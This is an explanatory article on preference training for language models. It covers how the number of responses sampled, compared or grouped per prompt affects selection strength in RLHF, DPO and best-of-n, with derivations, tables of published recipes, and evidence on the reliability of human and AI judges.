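# Comparison pool size in preference training: how the number of responses compared sets the strength of selection

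## Where are responses compared in preference training, and how many at a time?

In preference training, developers compare several of a language model's responses to the same prompt and adjust the model to favour the better ones. This stage comes late in building the model, after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a set of example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Imitation falls short on tasks like writing a condolence letter, where there is no single ideal answer to copy. Comparison still works on these tasks because a reader who could not write the best letter can often tell which of two is better. The classic form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though an AI judge now often does the comparing.

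Recent reports on finished models mostly describe comparing two to sixteen responses at a time, though researchers have tried several hundred.

### One prompt, start to finish

Suppose the prompt $x$ asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, suitable for a six-year-old. The model being trained, called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Sampling from it four times will normally give four different explanations. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure the policy's change against it.

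Then a person, or a language model acting as judge, says which explanation is better. People are slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model on a stock of such verdicts. It gives any response a score $r(x,y)$ meant to predict what people would prefer. The link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until the formula assigns high probability to the judges' choices.

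In the standard two-stage version, which Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, set out as background to their own method, the policy then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two explanations and the trained policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37 nats. It is zero if the policy still matches the reference model. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes divergence. Without this penalty, the policy could drift toward any unusual responses that the reward model happens to score highly.

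Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model in the loss. It needs only pairs, each with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, give the loss for one pair as

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

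where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in Bradley–Terry. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both ratios are 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one brings the loss down only to 0.63. The constant $\beta$ acts as an implicit KL penalty.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning is simpler still. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as picking prompts, sampling completions from the current model, scoring them with a reward model, and running ordinary supervised training on the top ones. Rejected responses don't enter the loss. By contrast, reinforcement learning methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) use every response, scoring each against the others sampled for the same prompt.

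### Pool size, list length, group size

A single recipe therefore has several response counts. The pool size $n$ is the number sampled for one prompt, from which a person or an automated method selects. The list length $K$ is the number a judge sees in one comparison, or the number that one ranking loss covers. The group size $G$ is the number whose rewards a reinforcement learning update compares. The number of responses that remain after selection and are used in training is a separate count.

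A DPO recipe might sample 16 responses, score each one separately with a reward model, and keep the highest and lowest as a pair. Here $n$ is 16, and there is no $G$. The loss covers only the two responses in the pair, and the other 14 are discarded. Xiao and colleagues describe pairing the highest with the lowest as the conventional rule, usually with $n = 5$. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on deciding when to stop sampling, used 16 individually scored responses per prompt in the fixed-size baseline for its DPO experiments. Its proposed method starts with three samples and stops at 16 or earlier, so $n$ varies by prompt.

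*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also samples 16 responses per prompt in its RLHF stage, but almost everything else about the recipe is different. The judge is a language model trained to reason about two responses at a time before scoring them. Comparing all pairs would take 120 calls per prompt. The recipe instead arranges the responses in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16 calls and puts every response in two comparisons. A response's base reward is the average of its scores from those two comparisons. $G$ is therefore 16 and $K$ is 2, and no responses are discarded, because all 16 go into the update.

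The judging arrangement can vary while the responses stay the same. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) lists the options for $n$ responses and a language model as judge:

- scoring each response alone, which for 16 responses takes 16 calls;
- comparing every pair in both orders, which takes 240;
- comparing every response with one randomly chosen pivot in both orders, which takes 30;
- showing the judge lists of more than two.

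Developers compare responses in different ways. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has the judge compare every pair. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the judge compares each response with a separate anchor response, in an order fixed for each prompt so that any bias towards the response shown first cancels within the group. Beam's developers had also tried scoring responses one at a time, and found that the scores bunched into about a quarter of the available range. This is one team's experience with one judge, but it shows that $K$ can affect the training signal even when $G$ is unchanged.

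Sometimes $n$ and $K$ are equal, which is probably part of why people confuse them. Image generators such as Midjourney show a user four pictures, and the user picks one to enlarge. The user sees the whole pool at once, so $n$ and $K$ are both four. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when developers train the next model on the picked images.

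The same letter can also mean different things in different papers. Ferbach and colleagues use $K$ for the number of samples, and *BEACON* uses it for an adaptive number of samples, while Lambert uses $N$ for the number of samples and $K$ for the number kept. The completions Lambert keeps can be spread unevenly across prompts. His example has five prompts with four completions each. Keeping the best completion per prompt selects one from each. Keeping the five highest scores overall selects two from the third prompt, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and none from the fifth, whose best completion scored 0.6.

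Pool size is also harder to interpret when the responses come from different models. Melikidze and colleagues generate 30 candidates per prompt by sampling one response from each of 30 language models. Choosing among those candidates is partly a choice between models, while choosing among 30 samples from the policy only separates its better responses from its worse ones. The mathematics of selecting from one distribution applies directly only to the policy's own samples.

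### Sizes in recent reports

Training a single model can involve several of these sizes. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI used two responses per prompt to build DPO pairs for its reasoning model, with a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the chosen one and a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model as the rejected one. The developers used no judge for these pairs because they assumed that the larger model would answer better. For the non-reasoning model, they added pairs made from the best and worst of four completions, as judged by GPT-4.1, drawn from a set of about twenty models. Reinforcement learning then used groups of eight responses.

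The reported number of samples can differ from the number of responses compared. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) samples $N = 5$ responses from the model but adds one or two from the source dataset, so the highest and lowest come from a pool of six or seven. For new safety data, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model family, samples four responses and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest, keeping up to two rejected responses when scores tie. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) uses the smallest possible pool. Its online version of DPO draws two fresh responses from the current policy for each example, a pairwise reward model estimates the probability that each is better, and both enter the loss weighted by those probabilities. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the predecessor of the all-pairs recipe above, uses eight responses per prompt for RLHF.

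| Source | Stage | Responses per prompt | Who or what compares | What reaches the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026 | DPO, new safety data | 4 | AI judge gives each a score | best and worst, sometimes a second rejected |
| *Ministral 3*, 2026 | Online DPO | 2 | Pairwise reward model | both, weighted |
| *Olmo 3*, 2025 | DPO, reasoning model | 2, from two models | Nobody | both |
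| *Olmo 3*, 2025 | DPO, judged pairs | 4, from a pool of models | GPT-4.1 | best and worst |
| *Olmo 3*, 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 8 | Automatic checks or an AI judge | all 8, unless their rewards are identical |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025 | RLHF | 16 | AI judge, two at a time | all 16 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025 | RLHF | 8 | Reward model | all 8 |
| *LFM2 Technical Report*, 2025 | Preference pairs | 5, plus 1 or 2 existing | Jury of language models scores each | best and worst |
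| *BEACON*, 2025 (experiment) | DPO baseline | 16 | Reward model scores each | one pair |
| UltraFeedback, 2023 (history) | Preference pairs | 4, from a pool of models | AI judge | best and a random other |

The UltraFeedback row follows the description by Melikidze and colleagues. The table includes UltraFeedback because later open recipes borrowed its procedure, and comparing four responses has remained common since. For OpenAI's older InstructGPT (2022), people ranked lists of four to nine responses. Developers of the finished models in the table built pairs from pools of two to seven responses and used groups of eight or sixteen for reinforcement learning. The ten rows cover only developers who publish their recipes, so they are not a survey and provide no evidence about the settings used in closed laboratories.

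The pool size is harder to determine for other recipes. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring sampled responses with an in-house reward model and assembling them into pairs for DPO. It gives the total number of pairs (over 100,000), the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of epochs, but not how many responses were sampled per prompt. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open Swiss model, a judge independently rated 6,235,908 completions, but this total must be divided by the number of prompts to get the pool size. Lambert similarly calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

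### Why nobody notices

A DPO record contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, but not the other candidates. The record is the same whether the chosen response was one of two candidates or the winner among a hundred, and whether the rejected response was picked at random or was the worst in the pool. Neither the Bradley–Terry formula nor the DPO loss contains the pool size $n$. Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of picking a pair from their 30 candidates. Depending on the method, a judge had to look at none of the responses, two, four or all 30, but every method produced one pair per prompt.

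The number of responses sampled affects which ones end up in the preference record. With an accurate judge, the better of two samples sits on average at the 67th percentile of what the policy produces, and the best of a hundred at the 99th. A larger pool is also more likely to include rare responses, which the judge can't pick unless they are sampled. If the policy gives a certain answer one time in a hundred, that answer appears in about 4% of pools of four and 63% of pools of a hundred. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in their model of choice, picking one of $n$ samples multiplies the probability of any response by less than $n$. They note that a small $n$ therefore acts as a form of regularisation, keeping the new distribution close to the old one. A developer who samples only four responses to save compute also limits the selection pressure, perhaps unintentionally.

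A larger pool allows stronger selection but does not necessarily produce a better model. Xiao and colleagues raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 while still using the DPO loss and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The training files would have had the same format at every pool size, with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, but the Llama-3-8B-Instruct models got worse as the pool grew.

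## How much does choosing the best of n responses change the distribution?

Going from 5 samples per prompt to 200, as Xiao and colleagues did, takes forty times as much compute for sampling, but selection gets stronger much more slowly. The change in the distribution has an exact formula for best-of-n, the simplest kind of selection, in which a developer samples $n$ responses independently from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. We assume for now that the selector always finds the highest-scoring response and that no two responses tie.

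### What happens to a single response

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order, such as doubling every score, leaves the winner the same. We can therefore describe a response by its quantile $F$, the share of the policy's responses that score lower. For example, a response that scores higher than 90% of the policy's responses has $F = 0.9$.

For one random sample, $F$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With $n$ samples, the winner's quantile is below some level $t$ only if all $n$ samples are below $t$, and the probability of that is $t^n$. Differentiating gives a density of $n t^{n-1}$, where a single sample has a density of 1. So best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $F$ by

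$$n F^{\,n-1}$$

The two factors arise because the response has $n$ chances to appear in the pool and wins only if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower.

With $n = 4$, the best response becomes four times as likely, and a response at the 90th percentile of the policy's output about 2.9 times as likely. The median response becomes half as likely, and a response at the 25th percentile a sixteenth as likely. Responses above roughly the 63rd percentile gain probability, and the rest lose it. A larger pool raises this threshold, so good responses lose probability to better ones. With $n = 64$, a response at the 90th percentile becomes about a twelfth as likely.

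### Win rate, KL divergence and average reward

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the win rate and KL divergence of best-of-n from this density.

The win rate also follows from a counting argument. Suppose someone samples one more response from the original policy and compares it with the winner. There are now $n+1$ samples from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the best of them all. The fresh sample beats the winner only if it is that one, which has probability $1/(n+1)$. The winner's win rate is therefore

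$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplier over the responses that win:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(nF^{\,n-1}\right)\right] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log F]$$

For a single random sample, $-\log F$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the smallest $-\log F$ in the pool, and the smallest of $n$ such numbers has mean $1/n$. Substituting $-1/n$ for $\mathbb{E}[\log F]$ gives

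$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this argument based on exponential variables and extends it to other measures of distance. One of these is total variation, the share of the probability that has moved from some responses to others, which is easier to picture than KL.

None of these quantities depends on how the rewards are distributed, but the average gain in reward does. The last column below assumes that rewards are normally distributed.

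| Pool size $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Share of probability moved | Win rate against one fresh sample | Average reward gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 25% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 47% | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 78% | 0.94 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 92% | 0.98 | 2.34 |
| 200 | 4.30 | 97% | 0.995 | 2.75 |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from two samples to four adds 13 percentage points of win rate for two more responses per prompt, while going from 64 to 200 adds one point for 136 more. The reward gain flattens too, though less sharply. For normally distributed rewards, it grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\log n}$. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives the same growth rate, under what it calls strong assumptions, for how strongly best-of-n pushes towards high rewards.

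Once $n$ is large, each doubling of the pool adds about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence. Between $n = 16$ and $n = 200$, the win rate barely rises, but the KL divergence more than doubles. A developer who tracked only the win rate would think that selection had nearly stopped getting stronger, while the distribution was still narrowing towards the top few percent of responses.

Even so, logarithmic growth makes best-of-n poorly suited to moving a policy far. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. To move that far, best-of-n would need a pool of about 60,000 responses, many more than any recipe in the previous section uses.

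KL measures the total change in the distribution, including changes a reader wouldn't care about. Gui and colleagues trained models with several methods and found large changes in response length that the estimated KL did not reflect. The same KL can correspond to somewhat better answers or to answers twice as long.

### When the KL formula overstates the change

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is only an upper bound on the divergence. Researchers had treated it as the exact value for years. The derivation above assumed that $F$ varies continuously, so a larger pool could always contain a slightly better response. But a language model has a finite number of possible responses, and for some prompts very few are plausible.

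Their smallest example has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all $n$ samples are that response, which has probability $1/2^n$. The KL divergence is then

$$\log 2 - h\!\left(\frac{1}{2^n}\right)$$

where $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. At $n = 4$ the true divergence is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At $n = 64$ the true divergence is 0.69 nats and the formula gives 3.17. The true value can never exceed $\log 2$, because the most that selection can do is turn a 50% response into a 100% response. Once the better response is almost certain to be in the pool, further samples are duplicates.

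The win rate falls short of $n/(n+1)$ for the same reason. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate in this example approaches 0.75 as the pool grows. Beirami and colleagues show that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound in general.

How loose the KL formula is depends on how probable individual responses are. If no response has probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. When responses are long and the policy would give each one less than once in a million samples, the error at $n = 16$ is negligible, at most 0.0005 nats. For prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around $n = 20$ in tests with Google's Gemma 9B model.

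When the best responses are rare, the true KL divergence can rise in steps as $n$ grows. Beirami and colleagues construct an example with 200 possible responses, where the best three have probabilities of one in 100,000, one in 1,000 and one in 10. The divergence levels off, then climbs again when the pool becomes large enough to contain the next rare response, at around $n = 1{,}000$ and again at around $n = 100{,}000$. The smooth formula misses these steps, but their proposed replacement, which uses the reference model's probability of the winning response, follows them closely on average.

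Coarse scores limit the divergence in the same way as having few distinct possible responses. Suppose a judge only passes or fails each response, half of the responses pass, and the developer breaks ties at random. Even if the policy can write millions of different answers, selection can only remove the failures, so the divergence again stops at $\log 2$. With a 10% pass rate, it stops at $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. A developer who uses a pass/fail judge and a pool of 64 is therefore probably applying much less selection pressure than the table suggests.

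### How good is the trade?

Selection improves the responses but also shifts the policy's distribution. Whether another method could improve them more for the same shift depends on how one measures improvement.

Best-of-$n$ comes close to the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence. Gui and colleagues derive the optimal policy, which multiplies the probability of a response by a factor proportional to $e^{cF}$, where the constant $c$ sets how far the policy moves. This factor leaves the worst responses some probability and raises the very best ones further than the best-of-$n$ factor, $nF^{n-1}$, does. At the KL divergence of best-of-2, the optimal policy wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%, and the gap keeps shrinking as $n$ grows.

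Beirami and colleagues also analyse a simple rule that keeps sampling until a response passes a fixed score. This rule does less well than best-of-4 at the same KL divergence, with its responses winning only 73.5% of comparisons. But it needs fewer than two samples per prompt on average, so a developer who worries more about compute than drift might still prefer it.

The answer is less tidy when the measure is average reward. The policy that maximises average reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, the standard objective from the previous section, multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. This is an exponential tilt. It uses the size of the rewards, which best-of-n ignores. The two can still coincide, since

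$$nF^{\,n-1} = n\,e^{(n-1)\log F}$$

and this is an exponential tilt exactly when the reward is a linear function of $\log F$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only case of exact agreement for a single output with continuous rewards. It requires a maximum reward, with the responses' shortfalls below that maximum following an exponential distribution. Real reward models have no reason to produce that.

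Approximate agreement is easier to get. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n and the optimal tilt give nearly the same average reward when responses are long. They assume that the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar reach the same conclusion when each token can depend on the ones before it. Both proofs need a pool that grows exponentially with response length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response would need about 22,000 samples. The theorems explain why the two methods are related, but they guarantee little for a pool of four or sixteen.

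Normal rewards offer a better check at practical sizes. Mroueh shows that if the rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy at all can raise the average reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

When the rewards are exactly normal, the exponential tilt reaches this limit. Comparing the limit with the table shows that best-of-n gets 91% of the largest possible gain at $n = 2$ and 94% at $n = 200$, which is close, but not as close as for win rate.

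It can do much worse when one rare response is far better than the rest. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Original probability | After best-of-4 | After an exponential tilt with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.016 | 75% | 32% | 47% |
| Middling | 0.164 | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Excellent | 0.820 | 5% | 19% | 34% |

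The average reward starts at 0.09. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.24, and the tilt raises it to 0.32 without moving the distribution any further. Best-of-4 gains less because much of its movement is toward the middling response, which wins whenever the excellent one is absent from the pool. Yet best-of-4 has the higher win rate, 72% against 67%, because a middling response beats a poor one as reliably as an excellent one does. Which policy is better depends on whether the size of a win matters. Preference data mostly records only which response won. This is some reason to care about win rate, but a developer whose scores have real units, such as the number of tests a program passes, may reasonably care more about average reward.

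All of these comparisons assume that the selector's scores are the right measure of quality. The theory for imperfect reward models is still disputed, although Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ remains statistically optimal for win rate.

### A selector that makes mistakes

A person choosing among four pictures will sometimes pick the second-best one. Luce's choice rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer lists, gives the probability of choosing response $k$ from a list of $K$ as

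$$\frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \dots + e^{r_K}}$$

Ferbach and colleagues work out what one round of such choices from the whole pool ($K = n$) does to the distribution. Write $w = e^{r(x)}$ for the weight of a response $x$, and $S$ for the combined weight of its $K-1$ rivals. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of the response, its probability among the chosen responses is

$$p(x)\cdot K\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w}{w + S}\right]$$

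The average is over the competing responses, which come from the same policy. As with a perfect selector, the response has $K$ chances to appear, but here it is selected with probability equal to its share of the total weight, so the multiplier stays below $K$.

The difference between the two selectors appears when the pool grows. For a perfect selector, the multiplier of the best response keeps rising, up to the point where that response takes all the probability. For the noisy chooser, the multiplier of every response settles at

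$$\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]}$$

This limit is an exponential tilt with $\lambda = 1$ and does not depend on $K$. One round of noisy choices from an unlimited pool therefore gives the same policy as optimal training with a KL coefficient of 1, with the noise in the choices acting as the KL penalty.

A small example makes the ceiling visible. Suppose that half of the policy's responses are good and half are bad, and that the chooser prefers a good one to a bad one 75% of the time. This corresponds to $e^r = 3$ for a good response and $e^r = 1$ for a bad one. With two responses there are three possible cases:

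- both are good (probability 1/4), and the choice is certainly good;
- one is good and one is bad (probability 1/2), and the choice is good 75% of the time;
- both are bad (probability 1/4), and the choice is certainly bad.

The chooser therefore ends up with a good response with probability $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.625$. The same calculation for larger pools gives:

| Responses compared | Noisy chooser picks a good one | Perfect selector picks a good one |
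|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.738 | 0.99998 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 1 |

The noisy chooser with an unlimited pool does exactly as well as the perfect selector with two responses. A larger pool reduces the risk of having no good response to choose from, but it doesn't prevent mistaken choices, because it also adds bad responses that could be chosen. Luce's rule is equivalent to adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total, and the largest noise value tends to be larger in a larger pool.

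When the chooser is noisy, the most that one round of selection can raise the average reward depends on how widely rewards vary compared with the noise. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one Bradley–Terry point, the chooser picks the better of two responses one standard deviation apart 73% of the time. One round can then raise the average reward by at most one standard deviation, however many responses the chooser compares. A chooser that always picks the highest-reward response raises the average by slightly more than that with only four responses.

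Ferbach and colleagues also prove a minimum gain. If rewards have an upper limit, one round raises the average of $e^r$ by at least an amount proportional to its variance. This minimum depends on the pool size only through the factor $(K-1)/K$, which is 0.5 for two responses and 0.75 for four. Because the factor never exceeds 1, the guaranteed gain with two responses is at least half of the guaranteed gain with any larger pool. More rounds of training on the chosen responses would also add selection pressure, and would move the policy past the one-round ceiling.

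Luce's rule assumes that a person who picks the better of two responses 75% of the time applies the same scores, with the same amount of noise, when choosing among sixteen.

### Soft best-of-n

A developer can also add noise to the selection deliberately. In soft best-of-n, the developer samples $n$ responses, scores them, and picks response $i$ at random with probability proportional to

$$e^{r_i/\lambda}$$

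The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strict the choice is. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the rule reduces to ordinary best-of-n, which always picks the highest-scoring response. As $\lambda$ grows, the rule approaches a uniform random pick from the pool, which is equivalent to drawing one sample from the original policy. At $\lambda = 1$, it is Luce's choice rule.

In the example with good and bad responses, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of picking a good response from 0.694 to 0.83 with a pool of four. The upper limit as the pool grows rises from 0.75 to 0.90. With $\lambda = 2$, this limit is 0.63.

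The temperature separates two things that ordinary best-of-n ties together. With $\lambda$ fixed, a growing pool brings the selected distribution closer and closer to the exponential tilt with that $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ sets the target and $n$ sets how accurately selection hits it. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the remaining KL divergence from the target shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is at most

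$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ and $n = 16$ this bound is 0.02 nats, so sixteen samples are plenty. At $\lambda = 0.25$ the bound for the same pool rises to 0.82 nats, and lowering it to 0.2 takes about 64 samples. A strict target needs a big pool because it puts most of its weight on responses that a small pool often won't contain. Ordinary best-of-4 missed the target badly in the three-response example for the same reason.

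Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the movement away from the original policy. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n is at most

$$\log\left(\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-R_{\max}/\lambda}}\right)$$

This bound never exceeds $\log n$ or $R_{\max}/\lambda$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy can move at most 2 nats, even with a pool of a million responses. When $\lambda$ is close to 0, the bound is looser than the exact formula because it gives $\log n$ without subtracting $(n-1)/n$. The bound is useful at moderate temperatures, where a developer can enlarge the pool without selection pressure growing indefinitely. Aminian and colleagues recommend this mainly as protection against a faulty reward model.

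## Do people and AI judges compare many responses as reliably as two?

OpenAI had InstructGPT's labelers rank four to nine responses at a time to collect comparisons faster, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking implicitly compares every response with every other, so ranking $K$ responses produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

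At first the extra pairs did harm. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. Each response in a list of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could update the model on the same response eight separate times. The team fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single element of a training batch. The reward model then scores each response once, and the loss for the prompt is the average over its pairs:

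$$-\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The averaging gives a prompt with 36 pairs the same weight as one with 6. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons rose considerably.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports that most later developers have instead trained their reward models on two-way comparisons. Whether they lost anything by doing so depends on how much information a longer list of responses provides, how much effort it takes to judge, and how reliably the judge can compare that many responses.

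### What 36 pairs are worth

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain much less information than 36 separate comparisons would. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows, so the third pair adds no information.

One can measure the redundancy in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing the best of $K$ responses gives at most $\log_2 K$ bits, because there are $K$ possible choices, and ranking all of them gives at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits, because there are $K!$ possible orders.

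| Responses in the list | Pairs | Choosing the best (bits) | Full ranking (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| 16 | 120 | 4 | 44.3 |

A ranking of nine responses contains only about half a bit of information per pair, but in total it still contains nearly six times as much information as a choice of the best response from the same list.

These are upper limits, and real labelers fall well short of them. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If every pair has a right answer, and two labelers are equally accurate and err independently, 73% agreement means each is right 84% of the time. A verdict that accurate carries only about 0.36 bits of information.

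### The effort of judging a longer list

A judge can find the best of $n$ responses by knockout, comparing them two at a time and dropping the loser. This takes exactly $n-1$ comparisons, because every response except the winner must lose once. Comparisons can run in parallel, so a knockout takes only about $\log_2 n$ rounds. For 16 responses, that means 15 comparisons in four rounds.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives $\log_2 n$ as the number of comparisons needed to find the best of $n$ responses, but this is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The mistake understates the labelling work, which matters because the paper recommends larger pools when human labels are scarce. Finding the best of 16 responses takes 15 comparisons over four rounds, and the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the pool. Ranking the whole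 pool takes even more. Sorting nine responses, for example, requires at least 19 comparisons, because each one supplies at most one bit of the 18.5 needed to determine the order.

Mistakes also accumulate over the rounds. If the judge is right 84% of the time in each match, the best of 16 responses wins all four rounds with probability $0.84^4$, or about 50%. Taking the majority of three independent votes per match would raise this to about 75%, but would require 45 comparisons instead of 15.

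Showing a labeler nine responses together saves reading, because each needs to be read only once, while 36 separate pairs would need 72 readings if labelers remembered nothing between pairs. Reading seems to take most of the time when responses are long. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) timed annotators as they compared two long answers based on a source document. Choosing between the two took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also highlighted the passages they liked and disliked and ticked reasons, the task took 455 seconds, only 9% more. Further judgments about text that someone has already read therefore add little time, but a third or fourth long answer would still take time to read.

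Choice experiments in economics have directly measured how list length affects decision time, though with easier material. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, had 138 people choose from menus of two, three and four options, where each option was a pair of gift cards. When people picked a single option, they took an average of 5.8 seconds with two options, 7.3 with three and 8.3 with four. Doubling the number of options increased the time by only 42%, so the time per option fell. But the same six options recurred across 50 menus, and people soon knew them. A labeler comparing four new essays has to read all four, so the time saved per essay would probably be smaller.

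Gerasimou also let people pick several options if they liked them equally. They chose just one 84% of the time when there were two options, but only 29% of the time when there were four. A labeling form that requires one winner from a long list may therefore force labelers to make many choices they would rather leave open.

### How consistent people are

People often disagree even when comparing only two responses. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. About 39% of pairs diverged. In the timing study by CH-Wang and colleagues, four annotators reached only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

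Part of this is disagreement between people with different tastes, but people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but one would expect people to be less consistent on close calls.

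Longer lists contain more close calls. If the quality of responses is normally distributed, two random responses lie 1.13 standard deviations apart on average. In a list of nine, neighbours in the ranking lie 0.37 apart on average, and the best response leads the runner-up by 0.55. If one standard deviation equals one Bradley–Terry point, a judge would pick the better response 76% of the time at a gap of 1.13 and 59% of the time at a gap of 0.37. So a full ranking makes labelers order many pairs they can barely tell apart, even if they judge each pair as well as they would in isolation. It also contains some very easy pairs, since the best and worst of nine are almost three standard deviations apart on average.

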